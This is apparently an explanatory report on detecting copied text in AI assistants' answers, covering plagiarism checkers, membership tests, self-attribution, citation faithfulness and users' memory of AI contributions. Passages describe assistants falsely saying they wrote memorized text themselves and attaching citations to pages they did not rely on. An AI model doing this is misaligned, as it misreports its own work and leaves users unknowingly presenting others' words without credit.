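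Influence estimates currently seem more useful for studying kinds of documents than for tracing sentences. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's training data. Literature had a particularly strong influence on the model's answers to questions about social situations. Unlearning the most influential literary documents lowered the model's score on those questions more than unlearning random ones did. The estimates had therefore identified documents that mattered, but the sample contained under 0.5% of the corpus, so the study would probably have missed the source of any particular sentence.

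### Plagiarism checkers, AI detectors and membership tests

People who can't search a model's training data often turn to other tools, which are easy to confuse. A plagiarism checker compares a text with an index of published work. An AI-text detector estimates whether a machine wrote the text, usually without looking for a source. A membership test estimates whether a passage was in a particular model's training data. If all three worked perfectly, they would give these results:

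| Text | Plagiarism checker | AI-text detector | Membership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passage that an assistant reproduced from memory | Match | No clear right answer | In the training data |
| New paragraph by an assistant | No match | Machine | Not in the training data |
| Paragraph that a student copied from a page a person wrote yesterday | Match, if the index includes the page | Human | Not in the training data |
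| Student's own new paragraph | No match | Human | Not in the training data |

The first row has no clear answer for the detector because a passage can be both machine-produced and copied. People wrote most of the words in the black hole passage that Claude 3 Opus reproduced, so labeling it human-written would be accurate about the wording but not about how the student got it. A detector's result wouldn't show that the passage came from Wikipedia, so a student worried about copying needs a plagiarism checker. But a teacher can't conclude from a clean plagiarism report that the student wrote the essay.

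Plagiarism checkers may also miss text that an assistant has reworded. In the test of rewritten medical manuscripts, iThenticate matched no more than 5% of any version to a single source. If its index included the original manuscript, iThenticate traced at most 5% of the rewrite to the original.

Membership tests rely on the fact that a model usually assigns higher probabilities to text it has trained on. They therefore need the model's token probabilities, and they can mistake a predictable new text for a familiar one. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, try to correct for this with the following score:

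score = average of (ℓ − 0.5 × h)

For each token, ℓ measures how improbable the model rated the actual token, and h measures how uncertain the model's prediction was. The score averages over only the first appearance of each token, and a lower score suggests training data. Suppose two texts both have an average ℓ of 2, but the average h is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. Their scores are 1.5 and 0.5. The second text is more likely to be training data because the model predicted it equally well despite being more uncertain about what would come next.

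The method outperformed seven others but still missed most of the training data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of texts outside the training data, it identified 22.0% of training texts from Wikipedia and 14.4% from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. If one in ten of the texts checked came from the training data, about two-thirds of the flagged texts would be false alarms, even at the Wikipedia rate. The researchers tested older open models, with at most 20 billion weights.

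Tests that use more computation have limits too. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) used a stronger test that trains many extra models for comparison. In practical settings, it would rank a random training text above a random unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even a reliable membership test would be of limited use to someone reading an assistant's answer. A model can train on a document without ever reproducing it, so the test can't show that the answer came from that document. Testing the answer itself is also difficult because the model favours likely tokens when it writes, so it may assign high probability to new text as well as to memorized text.

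### "Nearly 60% of ChatGPT outputs contain plagiarism"

Copyleaks sells plagiarism checkers and AI detectors. For *Is ChatGPT Plagiarism?*, the company had GPT-3.5 write 1,045 texts in 26 subjects, averaging 412 words each. Its plagiarism checker found "some form of plagiarized content" in 59.7% of them, a figure that is widely repeated.

The 59.7% figure is the proportion of texts with any match, so it doesn't measure how much of each text matched. A 412-word answer with one matching 10-word phrase would be about 2% unoriginal, but it would count just as much as an answer copied from start to finish. Copyleaks doesn't say how long a match had to be.

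Copyleaks also counts small changes and paraphrases as plagiarism, and combines them with identical wording into a similarity score. One computer science text scored 100%, and Copyleaks calls it "completely unoriginal". But no text in the study had more than 27.0% identical wording, so at least 73% of this one must have matched as small changes or paraphrases. Two correct explanations of the same algorithm may well look like paraphrases of each other.

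The differences between subjects suggest the same problem. The average similarity score was 31.3% for physics and 0.9% for theatre. There are fewer ways to state a law of physics than to answer a question about a play. Some of the physics matches could still be real copying, since textbook definitions appear on many websites and models memorize repeated text. To separate the two explanations, Copyleaks would have needed to run its checker on physics answers that people had written independently, but it reports no such comparison.

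The results also apply only to GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Readers can conclude only that Copyleaks' checker found something similar to existing text in most of that model's answers. To interpret any similarity score, a reader still has to check how long the matching passages are and whether they are identical, paraphrased or correctly quoted.

### Who can search the training data

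OLMoTrace and SimpleTrace work only with a complete, searchable copy of the training corpus. Barmina and colleagues note that this rules out most open-weight models, because a company can publish a model's weights without publishing what it trained on. Besides Olmo, Willison names only two competing models with open training data, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can't search those assistants' training data.

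The best alternative is to search the public web, as Aerni and colleagues did. If the search finds nothing, the user can't tell whether the text is new or the source is missing from the index.

The companies don't have this problem. Liu and colleagues say that any provider with access to its model's full training data could use OLMoTrace, and a provider could show users the matching excerpts without publishing the rest of the corpus. They also warn that tracing could make copyrighted text and personal information in the training data easier to find.

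## Whether an assistant can name the source of its own words

Someone who suspects copying but cannot trace the text may ask the assistant, "Did you copy this?" The assistant will probably reply fluently, but it generates the reply the same way it generated the text. Without retrieval, it has no record of which document a sentence came from.

Suppose the user asks about the black hole passage that Claude 3 Opus reproduced. The model's context contains the request, the passage and the question, but not the Wikipedia article, so the model answers without comparing the two texts. It may reply that the passage closely follows Wikipedia, which would be true but would also be a good guess about almost any encyclopedia-style paragraph. Or it may reply that it wrote the passage from scratch, because assistants often describe their work that way.

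*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an assistant that calls itself uncertain may only be repeating the way people express uncertainty in its training data. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues, in which models predicted their own judgments about grammar no better than an outside model with the same knowledge could. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model's description of how it produced a piece of "creative" writing isn't valid introspection. They accept a minimal case of introspection, in which a model correctly worked out its own temperature setting.

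Self-reports may still be somewhat informative, however. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes distinguish output they intended from words that someone else inserted into their answer, by checking their earlier internal activity. But a regurgitated passage would presumably pass this check, since the model produced it like any other text. The check wouldn't show whether the passage had first appeared in a source such as an encyclopedia.

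### Recognising text from the training data

Models can often recognise a memorized passage when it is shown among alternatives. In *DE-COP* (2024), Duarte, Zhao and colleagues gave models a book passage and three paraphrases, and asked which was the original. They repeated each question with the options in all 24 possible orders, because models tend to favour particular positions. On older books that were probably in the training data, ChatGPT chose correctly 72.0% of the time and Claude 2.1 73.4%. Guessing would give 25%, and ten people who tried a sample of the questions averaged 34%.

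A model might also spot the original by its style, so Duarte and colleagues compared these results with scores on books published after the models' training data ended. The models did much better on the older books, which suggests they had seen the text. Claude separated old books from new ones slightly less well when ChatGPT, not Claude, had written the paraphrases, so part of its success probably came from recognising its own style.

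*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies the same quiz to paywalled text from O'Reilly's technical books. GPT-4o's scores ranked a book from before the model's training cutoff above a later one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended two years earlier, the figure was barely above 50%.

The quiz is much easier than the user's question. The researchers supply the exact original and combine hundreds of answers about each book, while a user has one passage and nothing to compare it with.

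Membership tests find little evidence of most training text, even with access to a model's probabilities. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the training of OLMo 2 1B with some documents swapped, producing two nearly identical models, only one of which was trained on the new documents. Without a second model for comparison, the tests scored within 0.07 of chance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), tests on a model of similar size scored 0.60 for ordinary sentences and 0.83 for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies in the training data. Passages that assistants reproduce at length are probably more like the famous lines, so a model may contain better evidence about them than about most of its training text.

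Memorization may also be easier to detect from the model's internal activity than from its probabilities. *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a small classifier that uses this activity to label tokens as memorized or not, much like the probe that Zhang, Shang and Li used to suppress copying. However, some of the activity also reflects other things, such as certainty, and nothing in ordinary assistant training makes the reply to "Did you copy this?" depend on such a signal.

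### Asking a model to identify a source

The most direct experiment would be to have an assistant produce a mixture of copied and new passages, then ask it which ones it had copied, but nobody seems to have published one. In the closest study, *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had GPT-4o turn 480 research papers into proposals, rewording them to hide the plagiarism. They then asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to detect it with different amounts of help.

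| What the model could use | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Only what it had learned in training | 32.7% | 1.3% |
| A search of published papers | 68.5% | 51.3% |
| The source paper itself | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The models were good at comparing two texts but bad at identifying from memory which paper to compare. Gupta and Pruthi think GPT-4o did better than the other model from memory because it had written the proposals, but it still missed two-thirds of them. Every proposal in the test was plagiarised, so the results don't show how often either model would wrongly flag an original text as plagiarised. A word-for-word passage might also be easier to recognise than a disguised paraphrase.

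Naming the author of a quotation is a related task, and current models often fail at it. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, without web search, who had written each of thousands of quotations. They chose the quoted writers so that groups of different race and gender were about equally famous. On one of their two collections of quotations, GPT-5.1 was right 26.7% of the time, Claude 4.6 Sonnet did about as well, and several other models scored below 10%.

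When asked for a quotation's context instead of its author, GPT-5.1 named the right person only 13.0% of the time. For example, it identified Alice Walker as the author of one quotation when asked directly, but left her out when describing the quotation's context. It named nobody for 47.1% of quotations by white men and 63.9% of those by Black women. Even when the prompt included the author's name, GPT-5.1 failed to give the right name about 4% of the time.

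A context question doesn't always call for an author's name, as Berman and colleagues acknowledge. But the gap between the two prompts matters for copied text, because it shows that a model may leave out a source that it could name if asked. Asking an assistant where a passage comes from is therefore worthwhile. If it names Wikipedia's article on black holes, the user can open the article and look for the words, though an answer that the text is original leaves the user with nothing to check.

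### Training a model to name its sources

A model might do better if its developers taught it where its knowledge came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), using a model of 1.1 billion weights and 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers trained the model on the documents and their identifiers, then taught it to answer a question and output the identifier of the document containing the answer.

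The researchers tested the model on documents they hadn't used to teach it to name its sources. When training repeated a document's identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those. It got both the answer and the source right for about 42% of questions. With random eight-digit identifiers, its first choice was right 39.8% of the time. The software allowed only identifiers that existed, so the model could name the wrong document but couldn't invent one.

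When the identifier appeared only at the end of each document, the model couldn't name it unless it had also learned to recite the rest of the document first. The model had apparently linked the identifier to the whole text rather than to individual facts. This is a problem for an assistant that is supposed to credit a single sentence, and reciting the document before every citation would produce more copied text.

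In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved from invented biographies to more realistic material, including Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, and taught models to output document titles. Just adding the title to each document had little effect outside Wikipedia, so they also generated practice questions and answers that expressed the same facts in different ways. The best version with 7 billion weights cited correctly 24.4% to 32.6% of the time, depending on the question set.

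For comparison, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to cite sources from memory. On questions about scientific papers, its answers scored 93.0% for accuracy, but none of its citations was correct. On questions based on Wikipedia, 23.0% of its citations were correct, perhaps because a Wikipedia article's title is often the name of its subject. The comparison favours the specially trained models because the software restricted them to titles in the collection, while GPT-4.1 could write anything. Still, the result for scientific papers is an example of a model giving good answers without being able to identify their sources.

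Another of their experiments, which used a separate collection of fictional documents with 6,822 titles, comes closer to identifying a copied passage. They gave the model different amounts of information and counted how often its first guess at the title was right.

| What the model received | Titles added | Titles added, more repetition | Practice questions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
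| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

A copied paragraph is most like the second row. Repetition helped the model identify full documents, but the model still failed on nearly nine out of ten excerpts. Practice questions helped a lot, but this experiment doesn't show that the method would work on a commercial training corpus, which may have billions of documents, many of them containing the same text.

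Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, took a different approach and trained models to copy more. Their method, Quote-Tuning, is close to the reverse of ParaPO, which trains a model to prefer paraphrases. The model writes several answers to a question, and further training makes it favour the ones that share more text with Wikipedia. The researchers measured this with a score:

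quotation score = 25-character sequences found in Wikipedia ÷ all 25-character sequences in the answer

Llama 2 7B's average score rose from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions that people had typed into Google. When asked who had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, the original model wrongly named LeBron James. The trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, using some of Wikipedia's wording.

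Quote-Tuning trains a model to copy more of its wording from Wikipedia, on the idea that readers can trust that wording more than the model's own. However, the trained model didn't put quotation marks around the copied words or name Wikipedia, so a separate program has to find the matches. If a company used Quote-Tuning without showing those matches, its users would get more copied text without being told which words were copied.

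### How links get into an answer

Search-based assistants have an advantage over all of these models because they have real documents to point to. Systems differ, but the process is roughly this:

1. The assistant turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. Software fetches pages and places passages from them in front of the model, usually with a number for each.
3. The model drafts an answer.
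4. The model or another program attaches passage numbers to sentences, and the interface displays them as links.

The last two steps may happen together or separately. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a system from the company Cohere that predicts which documents it should cite, writes an answer without citations and then writes one with them. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering from fetched documents.)

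A reader can ask three separate things about the resulting link:

- **Support:** Does the page back up the claim?
- **Use:** Did the model rely on the page when it wrote the sentence?
- **Wording:** Are the words in the sentence the page's own?

Most tests measure only whether a cited source supports the claim, as Khan and Bhuyan (2026) point out in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Someone checking a fact needs that support, but assistants have not always provided it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, which found that search assistants often gave irrelevant or inaccurate citations. Assistants without search were worse. Huang and colleagues list studies from 2023 and 2024 in which up to 91.4% of the references that models wrote from memory did not exist. A link to a fetched page at least leads to a real document, but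 the model may not have used that document.

### Whether the model used the page

A model can produce an answer from its weights and then attach a fetched page that happens to agree with it. Researchers call this post-rationalization. The page may fully support the sentence, so checking it won't reveal whether the sentence came from the page or from the weights.

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether a model cites the passages it relied on. They gave a model five passages and had it answer a question with one citation per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. The passage it had first cited was still there, so a model that had relied on that passage should have cited it again.

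In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

To measure the effect of the planted words, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the model would have cited the passage anyway:

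effect = citation rate with the words planted − citation rate without them

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the effect was 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 percentage points on three sets of Wikipedia questions, but only 2.9 points on questions about web pages. Three search agents built from the same model did no better overall. Their developers had trained them with rewards for correct answers, which evidently had not taught them to cite the passage they used. The earlier study of Cohere's system found something similar, with the model citing random documents containing a planted statement in 116 of 936 cases (12%).

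These results show that a few matching words can determine where a link points. They are weaker evidence about what the model relied on for its answer, because the planted words partly state the claim. A model that read "Heath Ledger plays the" in the cartoon summary had some reason to cite it. The rates describe only the models tested, not current commercial assistants. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) reach a compatible conclusion by a different method in *How Do LLMs Cite?* They examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and found that its decisions to add a citation relied heavily on shallow cues, such as matching names.

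Word overlap might sometimes help an assistant credit the source of its wording. If the model copies a sentence from a fetched page, the shared words could lead it to link to that page. But if it recalls the sentence from its weights, they could lead it to link to any fetched page with similar wording.

### A linked sentence can still be an unmarked quotation

A link to a page gives a source for the fact in a sentence, but it doesn't show whether the assistant copied the wording or paraphrased it, since the page can support the sentence either way.

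The GDELT Project's *Is "Generative Search" Actually "Plagiarism Search"* gives an example of how much copied wording a search summary can contain. Its author asked a major search engine how to care for peace lilies and recognised parts of the answer from gardening websites. The author then searched for the answer piece by piece and used an internet archive to confirm that matching pages existed before ChatGPT's release. Several sentences matched the older pages exactly, and others differed by a word or two. One recommended misting the plant or keeping "her in a humid room, like a kitchen or bathroom", including the odd "her" from the older page.

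The author investigated this one answer because it seemed familiar, so it doesn't show how often search summaries copy. The author also couldn't tell whether the model had taken the sentences from fetched pages or from its weights. Rijo notes that this difference matters in court, where fetched text raises questions about a company's crawler and search index, while recalled text raises questions about its training data.

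Now imagine that an assistant puts a link after the sentence about humidity. Page A contains that exact sentence, and page B gives the same advice in other words. The link could have come about in several ways:

| What the assistant did | Does the linked page support the claim? | Did the model use the linked page? | Is the wording from the linked page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read page A, wrote a new sentence and linked to A | Yes | Yes | No |
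| Read page A, copied its sentence and linked to A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read page A, copied its sentence and linked to B | Yes | No | No, it is from A |
| Recalled A's sentence from its weights, then found A and linked to it | Yes | No | Yes |

All four links would pass a test of whether the linked page supports the advice, and they could look the same on screen. A student who pasted the sentence into an essay and cited the linked page would have credited a source for the advice in every case. But in the last three, the student would also have presented someone else's sentence as their own, and in the third, the citation wouldn't lead to the person who wrote it.

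A reader who opened the link and searched for the sentence would discover the copying in the second and fourth cases. In the third, the reader would find the advice on page B in different words and might reasonably conclude that the assistant had paraphrased it. The reader would have to search more widely to find page A.

An assistant with web access could run that search itself when a user asks, "Did you copy this?" Its reply would then rest on evidence from outside its weights, and the user could open the matching page. Gupta and Pruthi's results suggest this would help a lot, since GPT-4o detected twice as much plagiarism with a search as without one. Even with the search, it missed nearly a third of the plagiarism, so "I found no match" would be a more accurate reply than "I wrote this myself."

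## What readers and co-writers notice

An AI assistant often can't identify which of its sentences it copied, so readers may have to notice the copying themselves. No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers can do this when an answer mixes new passages with ones that match existing text word for word. Researchers have studied related abilities, such as telling AI writing from human writing and remembering who wrote a sentence, but those results can't be used to estimate how often readers spot copied text.

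Readers sometimes notice memorized text, as a GDELT Project writer did with the advice on peace lilies. But such cases become known only when someone recognises the text, so those that readers miss go unreported.

### Spotting AI writing is a different skill

In experiments on how people perceive assistants' text, participants usually judge whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, reports that people could tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones with 52% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In another experiment, people who received special instructions and examples reached only about 55%. The models in these tests are now old.

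These two figures don't measure how well people notice copying. Neither an AI-text detector nor a reader who always recognized AI style could be expected to flag a paragraph that an assistant had copied from Wikipedia.

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available, and warned 12 of them that an AI-detection tool would analyse the result. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose which was "written by a human". The judges didn't know that both writers had access to the chatbot. In 1,999 comparisons, they chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time.

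Most writers had pasted in the chatbot's text with few changes. On Tabach's scale, where 1 means an exact copy of one of the chatbot's messages, the median piece scored 0.978 without the warning and 0.953 with it. For many pairs, the accurate answer to the judges' question was therefore "neither". One writer never used the chatbot, and the judges chose that writer's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time, so they may have picked up on a personal voice in some pieces. But the overall preference is small, and the statistical test treats the 1,999 comparisons as independent even though they all involve the same 41 pieces.

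Tabach compared the writers' text with the chatbot's messages but didn't compare those messages with anything published earlier. If the chatbot had reproduced a paragraph from a newspaper column, a judge who called it human would have been right that a person wrote the words, and nobody would have discovered the copying.

Research on paraphrasing has a similar limitation. In an experiment described in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), 50 participants judged whether texts were machine-paraphrased or original, and a word-for-word copy would have counted as original. *Language Model Behavior* reports that people's accuracy was close to chance when they tried to identify GPT-3's paraphrases of Wikipedia paragraphs. This suggests that rewording is hard to detect from the prose alone, but it doesn't show whether readers would recognise a paragraph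 copied word for word.

A reader's impression of originality is also a poor guide to whether text is new. *Death of the Novel(ty)* collected 8,618 judgments from expert writers about expressions in human and AI text and compared them with how unusual the word sequences were. About 91% of the expressions in the most unusual quarter did not strike the experts as creative. New wording can be dull, and nobody asked the experts to look for copies. But judging whether a sentence feels fresh is different from judging whether it has appeared before.

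### Experts who were told to look for plagiarism

People have had more success at finding borrowed ideas, at least when they were experts, had plenty of time and expected to find something. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research documents. Twelve of the experts each reviewed three new proposals, chosen from five as the closest to their field, for a total of 36. The other 14 documents were examples from two earlier papers about AI systems that generate research.

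Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (a direct copy, with every part of the method matching part of an existing one). A score of 4 meant the document borrowed substantially from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the suspected source papers' authors whether they agreed. The experts gave 18 documents (36%) a score of 4 or 5, and the source authors confirmed 12 of those (24% of all documents). Only two documents scored 1.

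This looks very different from the result of an earlier study by Si and colleagues (2024), whose system produced 40 of the 50 documents. As Gupta and Pruthi describe it, expert reviewers in that study rated AI-written proposals as more novel, on average, than those by human researchers. The system had explicit instructions not to copy the papers it retrieved.

The two results are compatible because the reviewers had different jobs. Someone rating a proposal for novelty can reasonably give it a high score if the idea is unfamiliar. Someone looking for its source has to find candidates and compare the methods in detail, and Gupta and Pruthi's experts often spent over an hour on one document. In their reply to peer reviewers, Gupta and Pruthi compare this to looking for bugs in a program. People find more bugs when they assume some exist, and others can then check whether each one is real.

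Software didn't reliably catch plagiarism when readers weren't suspicious. The documents had passed the systems' own plagiarism checks. The plagiarism checker Turnitin and the literature search tool OpenScholar also performed poorly on the deliberately plagiarised proposals.

### How far to trust the experts' scores

The comparison would be stronger if the experts had also reviewed human-written proposals without knowing which were which, because we can't tell how often they would have found substantial borrowing in ordinary human research. After one peer reviewer raised this objection, Gupta and Pruthi used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a substitute, to search existing reviews of 990 human-written conference papers for complaints that would correspond to a score of 4 or 5. The rate of such complaints ranged from 0.8% to 6.3%, depending on the conference.

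This substitute doesn't solve the problem. The conference reviewers weren't told to presume plagiarism, and Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that reviewers without that instruction miss a lot. We would therefore expect those reviewers to report low rates whoever had written the papers. The difference between these rates and 24% could come from AI copying more, the experts looking harder, or both.

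Reviewers also worried about bias in the scores. Most documents had only one expert judge, and asking source authors for confirmation may not fully correct for this, because researchers may be quick to see their own ideas in someone else's proposal. Gupta was one of the 13 experts and gave six of ten documents a score of 4 or 5 in exploratory work before the main study. Even without those ten documents, the other experts suspected at least 12 of the remaining 40, and source authors confirmed at least six.

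People also disagree about what counts as plagiarism. Sakana AI, the company behind one of the systems the experts examined, has argued that many of the overlaps are missing citations of the kind human authors often omit too. This is a fair point about blame, but it matters little to readers, who don't learn about the earlier work either way.

These disputes arise partly because the experts were judging ideas. Two research groups can independently invent the same method, and people can disagree about how similar a method must be to an earlier one to count as derivative. A study of copied wording would be easier to score, because nobody independently writes the same thousand characters and a computer could find the matching passages before any expert saw them.

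Someone who suspects that a sentence was copied can search for it in quotation marks, even without knowing the subject. A reworded method has no fixed phrase to search for, so finding its source may take someone who knows the field. Without a search engine, copied wording may be harder to recognise than a reworded method, because a specialist can know that a method exists without remembering a single sentence of the paper that introduced it. The experts' success with ideas is therefore no reason to expect them to recognise copied wording by reading it.

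### Mistaking other people's ideas for one's own

A user who writes with an assistant also has to remember which text came from the assistant. Psychologists have studied similar memory failures between people for decades and call them cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. In classic experiments that Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published in 1989, groups of participants named members of categories, then each participant tried to recall their own answers and think of new ones. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), participants claimed other people's ideas as their own in 3% to 9% of cases.

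An account in The Marginalian (2014) of the same experiments adds that people plagiarised more often in writing than in speech. Nearly all of the repeated items they presented as new came from other participants rather than their own earlier answers.

In a later experiment, *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns finding words in puzzles with a "computer partner", which is something like using an assistant. They then tried to recall their own words and find new ones. They plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had, and the rate depended on how much time had passed and how thoroughly they had initially processed the words.

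According to the review *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, the leading explanation is that people have to work out where a memory came from. They may remember a voice, a page or the effort of thinking something up. When those details are missing, they rely on weaker clues, such as how familiar an idea seems or how easily it comes to mind. Fluent text that appears in the middle of someone's own document offers few such details.

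The classic results may not generalize far. *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* (1998) reports an experiment in which participants worked with real and invented members of categories and were then asked for truly original answers. They repeated the real examples more often than chance would predict, but they didn't repeat the invented ones. Some of what looks like unconscious plagiarism may therefore be people giving a common answer they already knew. A distinctive sentence from an encyclopedia is more like an invented example, and few people would reproduce one from memory by accident.

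But a person working with an assistant already has the sentence in their document, so they only have to misjudge where it came from. That is probably a much easier mistake to make than reproducing the sentence from memory.

### A week after writing with a chatbot

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues tested for this mistake with 184 people in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025). Participants thought of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans, and then expanded each idea into a sentence. They did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. When using the chatbot, they pasted in its text and could delete parts of it but couldn't type their own.

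About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether the idea was their own or the chatbot's, and then whether the wording was. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the second session would test their memory. The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often people were right.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
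|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People best remembered who had produced the idea and the sentence when they had done both themselves, and worst when they had put the chatbot's idea into their own sentence. In that case, they correctly identified the source of the idea only 37.7% of the time, worse than a coin toss, apparently because writing the sentence had made the idea feel like their own. They remembered the source of the wording better, but when the chatbot had written a sentence from their idea, they still credited themselves with the sentence about one time in five.

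The researchers also estimated how much of this was memory and how much was guessing. In their model, a person recognises a sentence they worked on with probability 0.86. They then remember who wrote it with probability 0.62, and otherwise guess that it was the chatbot with probability 0.60. The chance that they claim one of the chatbot's sentences as their own is therefore:

0.86 × (1 − 0.62) × (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.13

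For ideas, people remembered the source with probability 0.39 and otherwise guessed that it was the chatbot with probability 0.43, so the chance that they claim a chatbot's idea as their own is 0.86 × 0.61 × 0.57, or about 0.30. These probabilities are averages over very different conditions, but they suggest that people claim the chatbot's ideas more than twice as often as its sentences.

When people had written up one of the chatbot's ideas, their confidence about the source of the idea averaged 80 out of 100, and it was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong. Confidence was a better guide to who had written a sentence. Participants also claimed to remember working on 39% of the unfamiliar sentences about problems they had seen before, even though each of those sentences contained a distinctive proper name that should have made it fairly easy to reject.

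This is good evidence that people forget what an assistant contributed, although the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Participants produced mostly single sentences, all in one session of about 75 minutes. Real documents often take several sessions and involve more editing, which could make the source harder to remember. But people can usually reopen an old chat and check, and Zindulka and colleagues deliberately gave participants no such record.

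### Losing the source twice

When an assistant reproduces existing text, a user can lose track of the source. Suppose a student asks ChatGPT for an overview of black holes and receives a paragraph from Wikipedia, with no sign that it is copied. The student pastes it into a file of notes and adds a few observations. The student could still truthfully tell a teacher that the paragraph came from ChatGPT, but couldn't credit Wikipedia without searching for the text.

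A week later, the student opens the notes and can't remember which paragraphs came from the assistant. If the student mistakes the Wikipedia paragraph for their own writing, the essay will contain copied text that credits neither Wikipedia nor ChatGPT, even though the student never deliberately lied.

People lost track of sources before assistants existed, usually by taking careless notes. But someone who copies from a book has seen its title and author and can look at it again, while someone who copies from an assistant may have no such source to go back to. The student could learn from the chat history that the assistant supplied the paragraph, but not that it came from Wikipedia, because Wikipedia's name was never in the chat.

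Mixing one's own work with an assistant's seems especially risky. In Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, people misattributed about 20% of the sentences that the chatbot had written from their ideas. At that rate, a student who pasted 40 such sentences into an essay would later claim about eight as their own. If the assistant had copied one of those eight from somewhere, nobody would remember that it had a source.

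People might mistake an assistant's sentences for their own more often when the sentences are copied than when they are new. When Zindulka and colleagues asked participants how they had decided who wrote what, 58% mentioned features of the writing, such as tone, grammar or length. A sentence that originally came from a person may lack the features that people associate with AI. This is speculative, because the study didn't check whether any of the chatbot's sentences already existed elsewhere. Participants could choose only between themselves and the AI, so the experiment measures only the second loss, in which people lose track of whether they or the AI wrote something.

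### Cases where the source may have been obvious

OpenAI has offered evidence that copied text rarely misleads users. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed against the news publishers, OpenAI says its expert reviewed all 68 alleged copies from the chat logs and concluded that the source "would have been obvious to a user" in 63 of them (about 93%).

The brief doesn't explain how the expert decided what was obvious, and refers the court to a separate statement of facts. The argument around the figure suggests one possible reason. OpenAI says the publishers' experts forced its models to reproduce articles by using prompts that contained titles, authors' names or text from the articles. It argues that an answer can't hide the source from someone who has just supplied it. If users in the 68 conversations also named the works they wanted, the expert's conclusion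 would be reasonable for those users.

OpenAI makes this argument in response to the publishers' legal claim that it removed copyright notices from their articles during training and that this helped to conceal infringement. OpenAI replies that it had no reason to expect concealment if the source was usually apparent. It describes the expert's findings as unrebutted, meaning that the publishers' experts offered no evidence against them.

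The figure would be weak evidence about readers even if every judgment were correct, because no users took part. The expert already knew that each passage was an alleged copy and which work it matched, which makes clues to the source much easier to see. The expert also reviewed only alleged copies, so the exercise can't show whether users would have mistaken the assistant's newly written passages for text from the same works.

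The cases are also unusual because they all involve the plaintiffs' books and articles, which people may well request by name. The source could often be obvious in the 68 cases but rarely obvious in copies like the Nginx configuration file, which came from a request that named no earlier text.

Users can know the source of an answer, whether it is a linked page or a book they asked about, without knowing which words are copied from it. If a user asks about *A Game of Thrones* and the assistant describes a castle in George R. R. Martin's exact words, the user may mistake the sentence for the assistant's summary.

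### An experiment that could settle it

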